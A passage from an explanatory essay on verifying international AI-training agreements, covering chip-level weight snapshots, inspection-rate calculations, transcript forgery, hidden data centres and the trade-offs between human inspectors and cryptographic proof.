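The copies have to be taken at random moments because an owner who knew the moments in advance could swap in harmless weights just before each one. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy holds only a fragment of the weights. But even a fragment contains millions or billions of numbers, so another run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones by chance. The owner also has to keep transcripts of small runs, because nobody can tell from a fragment how large the run was.

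The register matters as much as the copies, because without it an owner could train on chips that no inspector knows about. Shavit would start the register at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips. Monitors would track each chip from the plant to its final owner, and if a chip went missing, its last holder would be responsible.

The inspector doesn't have to look at every chip. Let u be the share of the owner's chips that took part in a forbidden run, f the average number of copies a chip saves per day, and T the length of the run in days. To catch the run with probability P, the inspector needs to examine

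s = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − u·(1 − e^(−f·T)))

chips. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and uses 4,000 of them for 30 days, and each chip saves a copy every ten days on average. A chip in the run then has a 95% chance of holding at least one copy, so a randomly chosen chip exposes the run with probability 0.04 × 0.95, or 3.8%. Examining 60 chips gives a 90% chance of catching it.

Shavit calculates how many inspections a year would catch runs of different sizes with 90% probability, within 30 days of their end.

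| Training run | Operations | Inspections per year, owner with 100,000 chips | Inspections per year, owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Hypothetical model, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Hypothetical model, 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are much easier to catch because they use more of the chips. The calculation covers only runs at least twice as large as the rules allow, since a copy from the first half of a smaller run could have come from a run that stopped within the limit. Shavit estimates that catching runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as those in the table. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would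 take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world now has about 20 million leading AI chips, which would roughly double the number of inspections if they were as fast as Shavit assumed.

Shavit acknowledges gaps in the design. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. The firmware has to find the weights in the chip's memory, and different training programs store them in different places. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and there is no simple way to distinguish that work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt at first, and the guarantee would apply only to the rest.

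### A prover who can afford to cheat

The proof works only if the owner cannot fake a transcript for the weights that a chip saved. Unlike a thief, Shavit's prover may spend more on forgery than the training cost, because it wants a forbidden model and will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. If the forbidden run cost $100 million and the secret model is worth $1 billion to its owner, it is reasonable to spend another $200 million on a convincing false transcript. To deter this, forging must cost more than the secret model is worth, which may be far more than the training cost.

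It helps if the developer commits to the data before training, and the chip could log the commitment to prove that it came before any saved weights. In reinforcement learning, though, much of the data doesn't exist before training starts. A model's answer to a maths problem at update 5,000 becomes training data, and that answer depends on the weights produced by the previous 4,999 updates. The developer could commit to the problems, the scoring program and the random seed, and let the verifier regenerate the answers. But this would need almost exact replays, because a tiny numerical difference can change one token, and the model then continues from a different text. It also wouldn't work if the training used live conversations with users.

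### What verifiers could check today

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They see two main routes. One is confidential computing, which some leading chips already offer. It runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The other is to install new devices in the network equipment to record commitments to all traffic. They think these devices might take only months of focused work, whereas new chip features would take several years to spread.

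Baker and colleagues are more sceptical about existing chips. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such security features, and hardware flaws usually can't be repaired. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that both the chip features and the external devices could be circumvented until there is substantial further research. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

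| What the verifier wants to confirm | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A declared run matches its transcript | Partial replay, if the developer shares data and checkpoints | A cluster both sides trust, and reliable tests for false transcripts |
| A known data centre did no other large run | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Proven network devices and power sensors |
| No large data centre is hidden | Satellite images, ownership records, intelligence | Ways to find smaller sites |
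| Nobody did a small undeclared run | Occasional tips from insiders | A reliable method of any kind |

Work on the missing hardware is at an early stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which repeats computations on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Such systems are meant to check, among other things, that training follows agreed code and data. Another firm, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team attacking its test equipment and publishing the results, including failures. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development.

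External sensors would help check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing time. If the chips used more power than that work needs, or the work took suspiciously long, something else was probably running. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and the declared work accounts for 95% of their computing time over 90 days. The other 5% is 45,000 chip-days. By Shavit's figures, that is less than half of what the hypothetical model with 280 billion weights needs, but enough to train GPT-3 twelve times.

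This is why a developer cannot yet prove that nothing else was used. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are for activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months. They consider a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data to be within scope, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break that rule with very little computation. Fine-tuning is a particular problem. Harack and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to control everything people do with a model's weights once they are widely available.

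Hidden sites are the other weak point. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing all traffic in and out of a data centre so that the owner can later show that the traffic matches the declared work, but it explicitly excludes computers elsewhere. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements and conclude that, as dangerous training comes to need less computation, finding hidden chips will be the first task to become infeasible. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company, but located only 15% of the total in its survey of large data centres. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site just below that size, running at full speed, could finish the 280-billion-weight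 run in about 12 days.

### Inspectors and technical proof

Seven of the eight proposals include inspectors, while four include cryptographic proof of training and three include re-running declared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". Inspectors can count chips, find signs of tampering and look into unexplained rooms, whatever kind of chip the owner uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that such access can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet.

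But an inspector can't see what a running chip computes. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron readings to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable measurement for detecting harm in advance. Inspections are also labour-intensive and leave gaps between visits. They can expose unrelated secrets, which was one reason Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors.

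Technical proof is stronger on these points because it can cover the content of training, run continuously and keep the data private. But it depends on hardware that both sides trust, and it can't reveal an undeclared building. Neither approach can replace the other, since Shavit's plan relies on inspectors to confirm that the chips are genuine, and inspectors need the saved weights and transcripts to learn what the chips did.

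*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that states that don't trust the monitoring could give each other full visibility of the work on their chips or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. Inspectors can then verify that the chips aren't training anything, but the owner also loses all the permitted work they could have done.
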